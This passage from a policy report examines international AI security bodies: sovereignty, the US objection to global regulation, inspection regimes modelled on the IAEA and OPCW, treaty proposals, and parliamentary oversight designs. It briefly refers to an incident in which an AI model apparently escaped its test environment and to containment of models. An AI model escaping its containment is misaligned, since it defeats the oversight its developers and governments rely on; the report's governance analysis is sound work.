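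The division of work has become more confusing since then. By September 2026 Narayan was a minister in both the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, so several Commons committees could reasonably claim an interest. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to the institute's director, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked for a meeting in July and heard nothing definite until September, when the institute offered a date on which members would be away. Secrecy was probably not the reason, since the committee wanted evidence for an inquiry into AI and the workforce, but a committee that has to wait two months for an ordinary meeting is poorly placed to ask about classified exchanges.

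### What committees asked in 2026

The Hugging Face incident gave committees a good reason to ask how governments warn one another. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan about it. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what the incident meant for Britain's approach to AI safety, whether the rules on reporting such incidents were adequate, what ministers had discussed with AI companies about containing their models, and whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough. The rest of the letter dealt with a possible conflict of interest at ARIA, a public research funder whose chair had taken a job with Anthropic. She wanted a reply by 18 September and intended to publish it.

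These are sensible questions, but none of them concerns other governments. Onwurah didn't ask whether the American testing institute had told the British one about the incident, or whether the two countries' memorandum on testing had made any difference. Her question about reporting requirements came closest, because a full answer might have explained whom the British government tells when it receives a report. But a minister could also answer it by discussing only domestic law.

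In Australia, a hearing on 6 October dealt with OpenAI's access to an online portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI is American, and Australia had agreed in May to share findings about frontier models with Britain, so Australian legislators could usefully ask whether the United States or Britain had sent a relevant warning. They would have more trouble showing that anyone had broken a promise by staying silent, because the published accounts of the memorandum with Britain mention no duty to report.

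A committee can ask about such a warning without seeing a dangerous prompt or an unreleased model. It could ask when its government first heard of an incident, whether the news came from a company, another government or the press, and how long officials took to act. A foreign government might object to disclosing some of the answers, but ministers would then have to say that they had asked for its consent and been refused.

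## Whether such bodies reduce national sovereignty

A state gives up almost no sovereignty by joining a body that exchanges information, but a good deal by joining one that can overrule it. Whether a state loses sovereignty also depends on what "sovereignty" means. The US government, the most powerful opponent of a global AI regulator, mostly uses the word to mean freedom from outside control. Many smaller countries already have that freedom but have little practical control over the AI systems they use, and joining a body might give them more control.

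### Three meanings of sovereignty

In *Sovereignty: Organized Hypocrisy* (1999), the political scientist Stephen Krasner argued that people use the word for several different things, and that a state can have one without the others. He counted four, which reduce to three for most questions about AI:

1. Legal independence. Other states recognise the country as their legal equal, so it can make treaties and join organisations.
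2. Freedom from outside control. No foreign authority decides how the country governs itself. Krasner calls this Westphalian sovereignty, after the peace of 1648.
3. Practical capacity. The government can control what happens on its territory and what crosses its borders. Krasner treats these as separate abilities, but an AI attack over the internet tests both at once.

Taiwan governs itself and makes most of the world's advanced chips, although few states recognise it. Somalia kept its seat at the United Nations during the years when it had no working central government. A government can also give up some of one kind of sovereignty to get more of another. The members of the European Union used their legal right to make treaties when they created institutions that now limit how they govern themselves. They did so partly because they expected to achieve more together.

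*The Concept of International Delegation* (2008), by the law professor Curtis Bradley and the political scientist Judith Kelley, helps to measure losses of the second kind. States delegate when two or more of them give an international body authority to make decisions or take actions. Bradley and Kelley distinguish eight types of authority, from research and advice to making rules and judging disputes. How much a state delegates depends on the legal effect of the body's acts and on how independent the body is of its members. A council that needs unanimity is barely independent, since any member can block a decision. Majority voting and a permanent staff make a body more independent.

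### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, put the case against a global AI regulator to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council* and Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN* quote much of the speech. His argument goes roughly like this:

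1. A nation's own representatives should make its laws on AI. "The American people's representatives will legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf," Kratsios said, and he told other governments to do the same for their people.
2. A global regulator would take control away from them. Kratsios called the idea "a globalist scheme of control".
3. Harmless talks can turn into such a regulator, so governments must not let them "drift towards global governance".
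4. Nations can handle the risks themselves. The United States has worked with AI companies on testing new models, set up clearinghouses to coordinate the repair of software vulnerabilities, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses.
5. There is therefore no reason to pause the technology or constrain it with new global structures.

The administration had made a more economic version of the argument at February's AI summit in New Delhi. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) recalled that Vice President Vance had tried to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity" a year earlier. Kratsios also warned that bureaucratic oversight and centralised control would spoil the benefits of adopting AI, according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports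 at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presented rejecting global governance as a way to pursue "real AI sovereignty".

David Sacks, another of Trump's AI advisers, objects instead that nobody could verify whether China was keeping its promises on AI, so an agreement would restrain only the United States. "In this case, we don't have trust and we can't verify," he said, as quoted in the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026).

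The first premise is attractive, but it doesn't rule out an international body, because the American people's representatives include the senators who would vote on a treaty. Any worry that elected politicians will lose control applies more to a body that officials set up by memorandum than to one that a legislature has debated and approved. The second premise is true only of a body that can bind its members, and no existing AI arrangement can.

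Kratsios has better evidence for the third premise than his critics usually admit, because some supporters of international bodies openly recommend the drift he fears. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) proposes starting with voluntary pledges between AI companies and ending with binding rules and an international enforcement body. The plan may be sensible, but it gives a government that wants only the voluntary pledges a reason to hesitate.

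The fourth premise is much more convincing for the United States than for most of the countries Kratsios was addressing. According to The Korea Times, the United States has about 75 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15 percent and the European Union 5 percent. Kenya's parliament can regulate how Kenyan hospitals use an American model, but it would struggle to make a company in California improve the security of its test environment.

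In practice, the administration does accept some cooperation. Two days after the speech, the White House announced the dialogue and incident channel with China.

### Consent and capacity

The usual legal reply is that a state exercises its sovereignty when it agrees to a treaty. The classic case concerns the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship carrying munitions for Poland. Germany cited its neutrality when it refused to let the ship through the Kiel Canal in 1921, but the Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany, holding that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty".

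States that consent to join such a body largely keep their legal independence. Britain spent decades in the European Union and its predecessors, where other members could outvote it, and was still able to leave. Consent protects states less well from outside control, because a government that consents today also commits its successors and can't know every decision the body will take later. Consent can also be fairly nominal. Germany signed the Treaty of Versailles under the threat of renewed war, and a small country that joined an AI body to keep its access to chips would have only limited choice.

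The second part of the reply is that a state that refuses every international commitment is still exposed to whatever its neighbours' AI systems do. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, makes the strongest form of this argument. If artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would threaten everyone wherever it was built, no country could protect itself by regulating only its own companies. The argument also applies to less extreme dangers. A model that can break into hospital networks endangers hospitals in other countries, whose governments have no say over its safeguards.

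However, a state gains capacity only if the countries with the dangerous models join and keep their promises. A treaty among thirty countries that lack an advanced AI industry might limit their freedom and do little to protect them. The capacity argument therefore supports some kind of cooperation. Whether it also justifies inspectors or majority votes depends on what weaker arrangements can achieve.

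### Three versions of the same agency

This report used the treaty of a hypothetical AI Incident Agency to compare approval procedures. That agency could take three forms. Suppose that Tolva, a fictional country with one company that builds frontier models, is considering whether to join.

| | The agency only passes on reports | The agency also sends inspectors | Two-thirds of the members can also order a model's withdrawal |
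|---|---|---|---|
| Legal independence | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged if Tolva can leave |
| Freedom from outside control | Almost unchanged if Tolva decides what to report | Lower, because foreign officials can enter a Tolvan company | Much lower, because Tolva must carry out orders it voted against |
| Practical capacity | Slightly higher, because Tolva gets warnings | Higher if other members' companies are open too | Highest, provided that powerful members obey |

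The American objection barely applies to the first version, except for the fear that the body would gradually gain more powers. The founders could reduce that fear by requiring every member to agree to any new power and by letting members withdraw easily.

Whether inspections reduce sovereignty is harder to judge. Tolva gives foreign officials access to its company and in return learns what is happening in other countries' laboratories, which it could otherwise learn only by spying. This is a good trade if the inspections are reciprocal, but not if the largest countries can exempt their own companies.

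The objection is strongest against the third version. Suppose the other members vote to withdraw the Tolvan company's best model, and Tolva's government thinks they misread the test results. The government must still shut down a lawful product. It could tell critics at home that the same rule protects Tolva's hospitals from other countries' models, but voters who lost their jobs at the company might fairly ask who made the decision and how to remove those people.

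The United States already belongs to the UN Security Council, which can bind states that disagree with its decisions. In 2001, the Council required every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime. But the United States can veto Council resolutions, as can China, Russia, Britain and France. An AI body with the same powers and vetoes would probably be easier for Washington to accept, but countries like Tolva would bear most of the loss of sovereignty.

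### How nuclear and chemical inspections work

States have let foreign inspectors into sensitive sites for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments don't divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993.

| | IAEA | OPCW |
|---|---|---|
| Routine access | Declared nuclear sites; states without nuclear weapons that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must accept this | Declared military sites and many chemical plants |
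| Access at short notice | Usually 24 hours' notice, or two hours for a building on a site that inspectors are already visiting, if the state has accepted an additional protocol | Any member can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another, with at least 12 hours' notice before the team enters the country |
| Secrets | The host can arrange "managed access" to protect sensitive information | The host can cover equipment, log off computers and limit what inspectors test for in samples |
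| Refusal | The agency's board can report the state to the Security Council | The host has no right to refuse, but three-quarters of the Executive Council can stop an abusive request |

The five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers choose which of their sites to open to the IAEA. The treaty's most powerful members therefore gave up the least sovereignty, and other members have resented this ever since.

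Routine visits to declared sites can miss a great deal. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a research centre that the IAEA had visited regularly. That failure led to the additional protocols, which let inspectors visit more places and request more information.

Refusing an inspection has consequences, but they may not be enough to make a state comply. In February 1993 the IAEA asked to inspect two sites in North Korea that it suspected of holding nuclear waste. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council, which called on it to comply. After a decade of negotiations and suspended threats, North Korea left the treaty, and it tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. Inspectors had detected the problem, but only governments could act on it,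 and they disagreed about how much to risk.

The United States accepted chemical inspections with conditions. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26 in April 1997. The following year Congress passed an act that requires a warrant if a company refuses to admit the inspectors, and lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, an exception the convention does not contain. No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so this conflict between the act and the convention was not tested. Still, American chemical companies have admitted foreign inspectors since 2000, which makes it hard to argue that inspection in itself is incompatible with American sovereignty.

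#### What would carry over to AI

Continuations, a personal blog, suggests a similar organisation for data centres, which would track advanced chips as the IAEA tracks uranium. Such an organisation would know roughly where to look. Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, points out in Persuasion that one Taiwanese company makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, one Dutch company makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and large data centres are visible in satellite images. Miotti warns that this may not last, because better algorithms and smaller hardware could let developers do the same work with much less equipment.

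Sacks is too pessimistic about verification in general, but has a point about some promises. Inspectors could probably detect a very large undeclared data centre. They would find it much harder to tell whether engineers were using a declared one to train a forbidden model, because the building and chips look the same either way.

Managed access might solve part of the secrecy problem. A company could let inspectors run agreed tests on its own machines without giving them a copy of the model. The timetable for chemical weapons inspections would be harder to apply to AI. During a challenge inspection, the host can wait up to 108 hours after the inspectors reach the country before letting them into the site. Dismantling a chemical plant without leaving traces takes longer than that, but somebody could delete or move a model's files in an afternoon. AI inspectors would therefore need tamper-proof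 records made before they arrived.

### What the main proposals would transfer

#### A standards body without inspectors

The least intrusive of the recent proposals is by Robert Trager, a specialist in AI governance at Oxford. In an essay in *Foreign Affairs* dated 3 December 2026, Trager (2026) sees little hope of a binding treaty between China and the United States on the pace of AI development, at least for now. He proposes a standards body for AI that governments could found by a summit declaration within months. It would work like this:

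1. The members agree on standards. These might forbid the deployment of models that pose serious biological risks, require outside evaluation of AI companies, or allow AI systems to develop their successors only under strict supervision.
2. Each member puts the standards into its own rules.
3. The body reads those rules, certifies the countries that meet the standards and lists those that don't. It could also get data from the companies that supply computing power, and information from leading developers that agree to share it.
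4. Members trade AI technology only with countries that qualify. The Netherlands could withhold its chip-making machines from a listed country, for instance, and South Korea its memory chips.

Trager's main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. It began in 1989 with a short paragraph in a declaration by the G7, a group of rich democracies. The task force assesses whether governments regulate their banks properly, rather than inspecting the banks itself, and puts countries that fail on a grey or black list. Banks must then take extra care with customers in blacklisted countries, and many stop doing business there. The task force has grown from 16 members to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have committed to its standards.

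In Bradley and Kelley's terms, this body would have authority to set standards and monitor governments, but its decisions would not be legally binding. It could still put more pressure on a weak country than a treaty body with inspectors would. Most of the 200 jurisdictions have no seat of their own on the task force, and a country that faces a listing may have to rewrite its laws to keep its banks connected to the rest of the world. The country remains legally independent but loses much of its freedom from outside control.

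Perfil's *El lastre geopolítico de la gobernanza de la IA* objects that countries can join the Global Partnership on AI, which has 46 members, only if they endorse principles that many of them had no part in writing. An AI standards body could avoid this by giving every country it assesses a vote on the standards, but it would then adopt them more slowly.

Trager expects the United States and China to join, especially if their trading partners do. That seems optimistic about the United States. American leaders backed the Financial Action Task Force from the start, and its listings hurt countries mainly because banks everywhere need access to dollars. An AI body that listed the United States would be asking its members to do without most of the world's best models.

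#### Audits and monitoring

The law professors Craig Martin and Michael Kelly published a two-part proposal in *Just Security*, an online journal on law and security, in November 2026. In the first part, *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for both countries. If each country would rather race regardless of what the other does, both will race, even though both would be safer if neither did. But restraint becomes rational if each fears that an uncontrolled race could end badly even for the winner, and can see that the other is holding back.

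*A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) proposes that companies develop and release frontier models under constraints that people can verify, report and independently audit. If two countries adopted such constraints, the power each gave up would depend mainly on whom the auditors answered to. If auditors report to their own government, that government keeps control, but the other may not believe them. If they report to a joint body, they are in effect international inspectors. As a compromise, each country could license auditors whom the other also accepts.

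In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes an International AI Agency to harmonise and monitor national regulatory regimes. National regulators would keep the main tasks, such as approving risky projects in advance and collecting reports from data centres. A separate agreement on advanced chips, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would support the agency. States would transfer to the agency the power to check their regulators, and a government with weak rules could lose chip supplies as well as face criticism.

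#### Power to stop development

*International Agreements on AI Safety (2025)* goes further, proposing a treaty that would require developers who use more than a set amount of computing power to undergo audits of their models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. This would give the institutes far more power than they have today, when they can't commit even their own governments. The American objection would apply directly, since foreign officials could help to stop a project that American law allowed.

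The most far-reaching plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if anyone builds it soon. Its draft agreement would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would cap the computing power for training models, track advanced chips and ban research that leads towards superintelligence. Governments would hand over the power to inspect and much of their freedom to decide what their own scientists may study. The caps would have to fall as developers learned to do more with less computing power, so whoever set them would have continuing power over every member.

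*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects the more moderate option of letting research continue while governments prepare to shut it down later, arguing that the situation is already out of hand. It also notes that governments control nuclear weapons through separate treaties. Negotiators of AI agreements could do the same, so a country that refuses limits on research might still join an agreement on inspections.

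The argument that states consent to the limits placed on them doesn't fully cover a worldwide ban, because some states would refuse to sign. Miotti, who also wants a ban, would have members use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation to deter non-members from building superintelligence. Non-members would face these measures without having agreed to anything. Supporters therefore have to argue that sovereignty does not include a right to endanger everyone else. That argument is strong if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, and most of the disagreement about their plan is over that danger.

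### Dependence on American models

The United States can restrict what other countries do with AI without any international body. According to Miotti, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to bar foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's most capable models, Mythos and a scaled-back public version called Fable 5, and Anthropic had to disable both. It may have disabled them for everyone because it couldn't reliably check each user's nationality.

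Miotti is a campaigner and doesn't quote the order, so the details need some caution. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the American policy group ARI, says more loosely that the administration "effectively restricted" the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, and adds that officials asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 for a time. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, describes a wider practice in which American officials use export controls to decide which models are open to the public, which are limited to approved users and which are banned. It therefore seems well supported that the government restricted the models, but the claim that it did so through a ban on foreign nationals rests mainly on Miotti.

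A foreign hospital or ministry that relied on one of the models would have been affected much as if an international body had issued a binding order, except that its government had no vote, no right to notice and no way to appeal. The restriction may have been justified, since Mythos was unusually good at cyberattacks. But it shows that a foreign government can decide which models a country uses even if that country has joined no AI treaty.

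It also complicates the advice Kratsios gave in New Delhi. According to Telegraph India, he called full self-sufficiency in AI unrealistic for any country and defined real AI sovereignty as "owning and using best-in-class technology" for the benefit of one's people. Using the best American technology increases a country's capacity, but only as long as the United States allows it.

Chinese models are the obvious alternative. Many are open, so a user who has downloaded one can keep running it whatever the Chinese government decides. Even American companies rely on them, and MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers a choice of models. But he also reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and available only to approved users. China's World AI Cooperation Organization,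 which has 38 member countries according to Perfil, may help developing countries adopt AI, though some of them would then depend on China instead.

Smaller countries depend on the United States for information too. If an American model escapes from its test environment, the company and perhaps the US government will know first. Most countries lack Australia's close ties with the United States and the United Kingdom, so even a weak body that required its members to report incidents could considerably improve their access to information.

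PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to act together, making access to their combined markets conditional on testing before release and independent audits. More than 30 political leaders have endorsed the creation of an international AI agency. Each country in the group would have to accept common standards that it might not have chosen alone, but an American company would find it much harder to ignore the group than to ignore Brazil alone.

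The plan would work less well if the US government withheld American models in response, as it did with Anthropic's. The Netherlands could in turn withhold the machines needed to make the most advanced chips, but Kenya has nothing comparable to withhold.

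## Democratic accountability and designs for oversight

A country can belong to an AI security body and keep all its sovereignty, in the sense that outsiders cannot overrule it, while its parliament does not know what its officials do there and so cannot make them answer for it. Even a body that only exchanges warnings may be very hard to hold to account, because little of what it does needs a vote or affects anyone who would complain.

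### What accountability means

Politicians use "accountability" for almost anything good in government. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), gave the word a narrower meaning that one can check in practice. An official or organisation is accountable if:

1. it has to explain and justify its conduct to a particular person or body, which Bovens calls a forum;
2. the forum can ask questions;
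3. the forum can pass judgement;
4. the official or organisation may face consequences.

The forum might be a parliament, a court, an auditor or a journalist. The consequences can be as formal as a fine or a veto, or as informal as bad publicity, and they can come from someone other than the forum. An audit office that exposes waste, for instance, usually can't punish anyone, but parliament can then put pressure on the minister.

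Transparency helps accountability but isn't enough. If the network of testing institutes publishes the results of a joint exercise, anybody can read them, but nobody has to answer questions about them. A legislature that votes on a founding treaty is exercising control in advance by deciding what officials may do, whereas accountability in Bovens's sense comes after they have done it. For example, a committee chair holds a minister to account when the chair asks why a Canadian warning took four days to reach British hospitals and can embarrass the minister over a poor answer.

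The two can be hard to tell apart. Bovens mentions the Danish parliament's committee on European affairs, which questions ministers before they go to meetings in Brussels. A minister who can't defend a position may have to change it before the meeting.

International bodies considerably worsen the "problem of many hands" that Bovens describes. Suppose British engineers design a joint test, Americans run it and Canadians review the results, and a model that passes then attacks hospitals. Each parliament can easily question only its own officials, and each official can blame a colleague abroad, perhaps truthfully. Bovens lists four ways to assign responsibility: a forum can hold responsible the whole organisation, its head, every member equally, or each person for their own part. Punishing every member equally would be unfair, and judging each person separately requires detailed records. The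 founders of a joint body could make accountability easier by appointing a head who must appear before every member state's parliament.

### Dahl's argument that international bodies can't be democratic

The American political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that any arrangement of this kind could make an international body democratic. Dahl (1999), in *Can international organizations be democratic?*, concluded that such an organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". His argument goes roughly like this:

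1. In a democracy, citizens have substantial control over what their government does, mainly through public debate and elections in which parties compete.
2. Even in democratic countries, citizens have little control over many important decisions on foreign affairs.
3. An international organisation is further from citizens than their own government is. It covers more people, with more varied interests, and no parties compete for its offices.
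4. Citizens are therefore unlikely to get as much control over an international organisation as they have over their own government.
5. So the organisation can't be a democracy in any serious sense.

Dahl thought international organisations could be worth having, but that governments should count the loss of democratic control as a drawback.

The second premise fits AI security very well. Voters notice a war or a rise in fuel prices, but they can't see a classified test score, and few could interpret one. The third premise is a little weaker for a small body, since a committee of three friendly countries is less remote than the United Nations. Still, voters won't elect the members of a committee that tests whether models can attack water systems.

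The fourth premise is more doubtful, because it compares the international body with a national government that would otherwise be in charge. With frontier AI, the alternative is often a private company in another country. Kenyan voters have no control over the safeguards on an American model today, so they would lose little control if Kenya joined a body that set common safeguards. American voters have more to lose, since Congress could regulate the company itself.

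Even if Dahl is right that the organisation isn't a democracy, its members' representatives can still answer to their own parliaments. A court isn't a democracy either, but people can accept that if its powers are limited and somebody checks them. Belém Lopes and Casarões (2019), in *Can International Organisations Be Democratic?*, go further and argue that international organisations can be seen as "global polyarchies", using Dahl's term for imperfect, real-world democracies. Their argument rests partly on the organisations' rules for membership and decisions. Their view seems too generous for AI security, where such rules may make governments equal without giving their citizens any influence.

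### Judging international bodies by real democracies

In *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik (2004) accepts that international organisations fall short of the democratic ideal, but points out that every national government does too. He proposes comparing international organisations with what established democracies actually do. He argues that if an international body performs about as well as the national institutions it partly replaces, people should give it the benefit of the doubt.

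Real democracies often shield decisions from voters deliberately. Moravcsik gives three kinds of reason:

- Some decisions need expertise. Nobody wants a referendum on whether to license a medicine.
- People want protection from disasters and from future majorities, so they let courts enforce basic rights.
- Small groups with a lot at stake can capture policy at the expense of a large public that isn't paying attention. Governments sometimes delegate trade policy for this reason, because manufacturers who want protection lobby harder than shoppers do.

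Testing frontier AI models takes expertise, the possible harms from AI are severe, and a few companies care far more about the rules than the average voter does.

However, Moravcsik's main example, the European Union, had safeguards that a secret AI body would lack. When he wrote, the EU's revenue was limited to about 1.3 percent of its members' combined economic output, and its laws needed between 70 and 100 percent of the weighted votes in the Council. It also had an elected parliament and a court. Central banks, another of his examples, are independent, but the public can see interest rates and prices. If an AI testing committee did its job badly, the public might not find out until an attack succeeded.

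The fairest national comparison for such a committee is therefore an intelligence agency. Established democracies subject their intelligence agencies to outside supervision by special courts, inspectors or parliamentary committees with access to secrets. By Moravcsik's own standard, a joint AI body that runs classified tests would need something similar before it deserved the benefit of the doubt.

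#### Can such a body improve democracy at home?

In *Democracy-Enhancing Multilateralism* (2009), Keohane, Macedo and Moravcsik argue that international bodies can improve democracy inside their member countries. They say critics confuse democracy with maximum direct participation and compare international bodies with an idealised version of national politics. In their view, a healthy democracy also has to limit the influence of special interests, protect individual and minority rights, and base its decisions on good evidence and public argument, and international bodies can help with all three.

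The claim about special interests is plausible for AI. A company can threaten to leave a country that tests its models strictly, but the threat is weaker if several large markets apply the same tests. However, the same company supplies the models and often the first account of an incident. If the body needs the company's goodwill to get access, its staff may hesitate to criticise the company. The company would then have to win over one group of officials instead of three.

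Whether the body improves public argument depends on what it publishes. Members of parliament who now rely on companies' announcements would learn a lot from a shared, regular count of incidents. If a committee kept everything classified, they would learn nothing from it, and ministers could use its secret findings to end a debate they were losing. The benefit for individual rights looks small, because most AI security work consists of testing models and exchanging warnings. Keohane and colleagues grant that some international bodies harm democracy and say that governments should reform those where they can.

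### Oversight by parliamentarians from several countries

Legislatures have tried several designs for overseeing work that crosses borders. Some work through each legislature separately, while others bring together parliamentarians from different countries. The NATO Parliamentary Assembly, for example, dates from 1955 and has 281 members from the alliance's 32 countries. The Joint Parliamentary Scrutiny Group on Europol, the EU's police agency, has met since 2017 and consists of members of the European Parliament and national parliaments. The EU–UK Parliamentary Partnership Assembly first met in 2022 and has 35 members from each side.

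| Design | What members can see | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|
| NATO Parliamentary Assembly | Briefings from NATO officials; the secretary general's written replies to its recommendations | Nothing |
| Scrutiny group on Europol | Activity reports, threat assessments and plans; the director has to appear if asked | Nothing, although the European Parliament votes separately on Europol's budget |
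| EU–UK Parliamentary Partnership Assembly | Decisions of the Partnership Council, and relevant information on request | Nothing |
| Annual report to a legislature | Whatever the law or a minister's promise requires | Nothing by itself |
| Cleared committee, whose members may see classified information | Secret material, within limits | Usually nothing directly |
| Expiry date | Whatever the executive discloses to win renewal | The whole arrangement, if renewal needs a vote |
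| Budget vote | Spending plans, sometimes in a secret annex | Any activity that needs the money |

The NATO assembly is legally separate from NATO, and the alliance's founding treaty doesn't mention it. Its influence is mostly indirect. In 2019, for example, the Slovenian member Matej Tonin wrote its report on AI and NATO's armed forces, and the following year he became Slovenia's defence minister. The assembly has been much less successful getting governments to do what it asks. In 2019 it began calling for a centre for democratic resilience within NATO, but several years later the governments still hadn't set one up.

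The group on Europol has stronger rights, because an EU regulation sets them out. Since 2022, Europol's management board has had to invite two of the group's members to two meetings a year, where they can speak about matters such as the budget and foreign partnerships but can't vote. But Europol's most serious recent problem was found by the European Data Protection Supervisor, an independent specialist office with powers to inspect, rather than by the group. Europol was keeping huge amounts of data on people with no established link to crime. In January 2022 the Supervisor ordered it to delete the data, but that June a new law approved by the European Parliament let it keep much of it. Parliament's choice may have been reasonable, and because of the Supervisor's findings, Parliament at least knew about the problem when it made that choice.

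The EU–UK assembly can make recommendations to the Partnership Council, but it is hard to show that any of them changed a decision. The assembly's meetings also depend on the electoral calendar. After both sides held elections in 2024, it didn't meet again until March 2025, while the Partnership Council could still take decisions.

The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe is consulted earlier than any of these. Ministers need its opinion before they adopt a treaty, and it unanimously approved the draft AI convention on 18 April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. Its members regretted that the draft didn't cover companies as fully as public bodies. In its report on the draft, the Assembly proposed changes and wanted states to apply the convention fully to companies when they ratified it. The text that ministers adopted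 still lets states choose whether to do so.

#### Getting answers from companies

None of these assemblies has much power over private companies. In November 2018, members of nine parliaments met in London as an "International Grand Committee" to question Facebook about disinformation and privacy. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, declined to attend and sent a less senior colleague. The House of Commons used its own powers to make an American businessman visiting London hand over copies of internal Facebook documents, which were some of the best evidence in the British inquiry behind the meeting.

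A similar group on AI would also depend on the powers of its members' own parliaments. Most of the leading companies are American, so the US Congress is the legislature best able to force them to testify. A group without members of Congress could still compare what companies had told different governments and might find contradictions, but it would miss much of the relevant information.

### Reports, committees, expiry dates and budgets

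#### Annual reports and expiry dates

Annual reports are often the weakest of the designs, because a minister can fill one with general remarks about partnership. But a report that must include a particular number can have a large effect, especially if a law is about to expire.

The best example is Section 702, an American law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications from American companies. The FBI can search some of the results for information about Americans. The intelligence agencies' annual report of April 2022 showed that the FBI had made up to 3.4 million such searches in a year. Two years later the figure was about 57,000, mainly because the FBI had changed its systems, procedures and counting method. Section 702 was due to expire, and the FBI needed to persuade Congress that it had improved.

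In April 2024 Congress wrote some of the new restrictions into law and renewed Section 702 for two years instead of the five or six it had allowed before. An amendment to require warrants for most searches about Americans failed in the House of Representatives on a tied vote of 212 to 212. The expiry date forced a serious debate and the number gave it a specific subject, though the critics didn't get everything they wanted.

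An expiry date is a much weaker check if legislators don't know what they are renewing. Under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the US government secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls. Congress renewed the section in 2011, although the House intelligence committee hadn't shared with other members a letter from the administration describing the programme. Most members understood the programme only after Edward Snowden made it public. When the section expired again in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

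An AI body could publish useful numbers without revealing how to carry out an attack. It could publish how many reports of serious incidents it received, how many hours it took to warn all its members, how many models it tested and how often companies ignored its advice. If warnings became slower, a committee could ask why. As with the FBI's figures, officials would have some incentive to change how they counted, so an auditor should check the definitions.

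#### Cleared committees

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians shows what a committee with security clearance can achieve and how hard it is for outsiders to check its work. In June 2024 it reported that some members of parliament had knowingly or half-knowingly helped foreign states interfere in Canadian politics. The published version named nobody. The House of Commons then asked an existing public inquiry into foreign interference to examine the claim.

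The inquiry's final report, in January 2025, found no evidence of traitors in parliament and said that some of the committee's findings were more definite than the intelligence justified. The security-cleared committee had put the subject on the public agenda, which no ordinary committee could have done. But for seven months Canadians had suspected their representatives without being able to judge the evidence. A cleared committee on AI might similarly overstate what a frightening test result shows. Having a second body with the same access review its most serious findings would help.

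#### Budget votes

A legislature can stop a programme by refusing to fund it, even if the executive wants to continue. In 2003 Congress cut off funds for Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search large amounts of personal data for signs of terrorism. But journalists later found that some of the research had continued under other names in an intelligence agency.

Budget powers can also affect an international body. American laws from the 1990s bar payments to any United Nations agency that admits Palestine as a full member. When UNESCO, the UN's culture and education agency, did so in 2011, the United States stopped its contributions, which had made up more than a fifth of the agency's budget. UNESCO kept its new member, and two years later the United States lost its vote there for not paying. The automatic cut made Congress's threat credible, but it left Congress unable to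 respond when UNESCO admitted Palestine anyway.

Most AI security bodies would cost so little that a ministry could pay for them from its general budget. A legislature that wanted real influence over such a body would need to give it its own line in the budget.

### The European Parliament in 2026

The European Parliament has tried to influence AI cooperation before any treaty on AI security exists. Its constitutional affairs committee invited members of national parliaments, including those of countries hoping to join the EU, to a meeting on 14 April 2026. The agenda in the Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026) included a possible international convention on AI, cooperation between parliaments, and AI's effect on elections. The invitation came early, since national parliaments usually see a treaty only after governments have signed it.

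Emmanouil Kefalogiannis, the Greek member in charge of the subject, was to present a draft resolution at the meeting. His draft of 25 March compared AI with mid-twentieth-century nuclear technology and called for timely negotiation of a worldwide convention or treaty. It also argued that the European Parliament needed more capacity to examine the EU's international work on AI, and called for closer cooperation with national parliaments.

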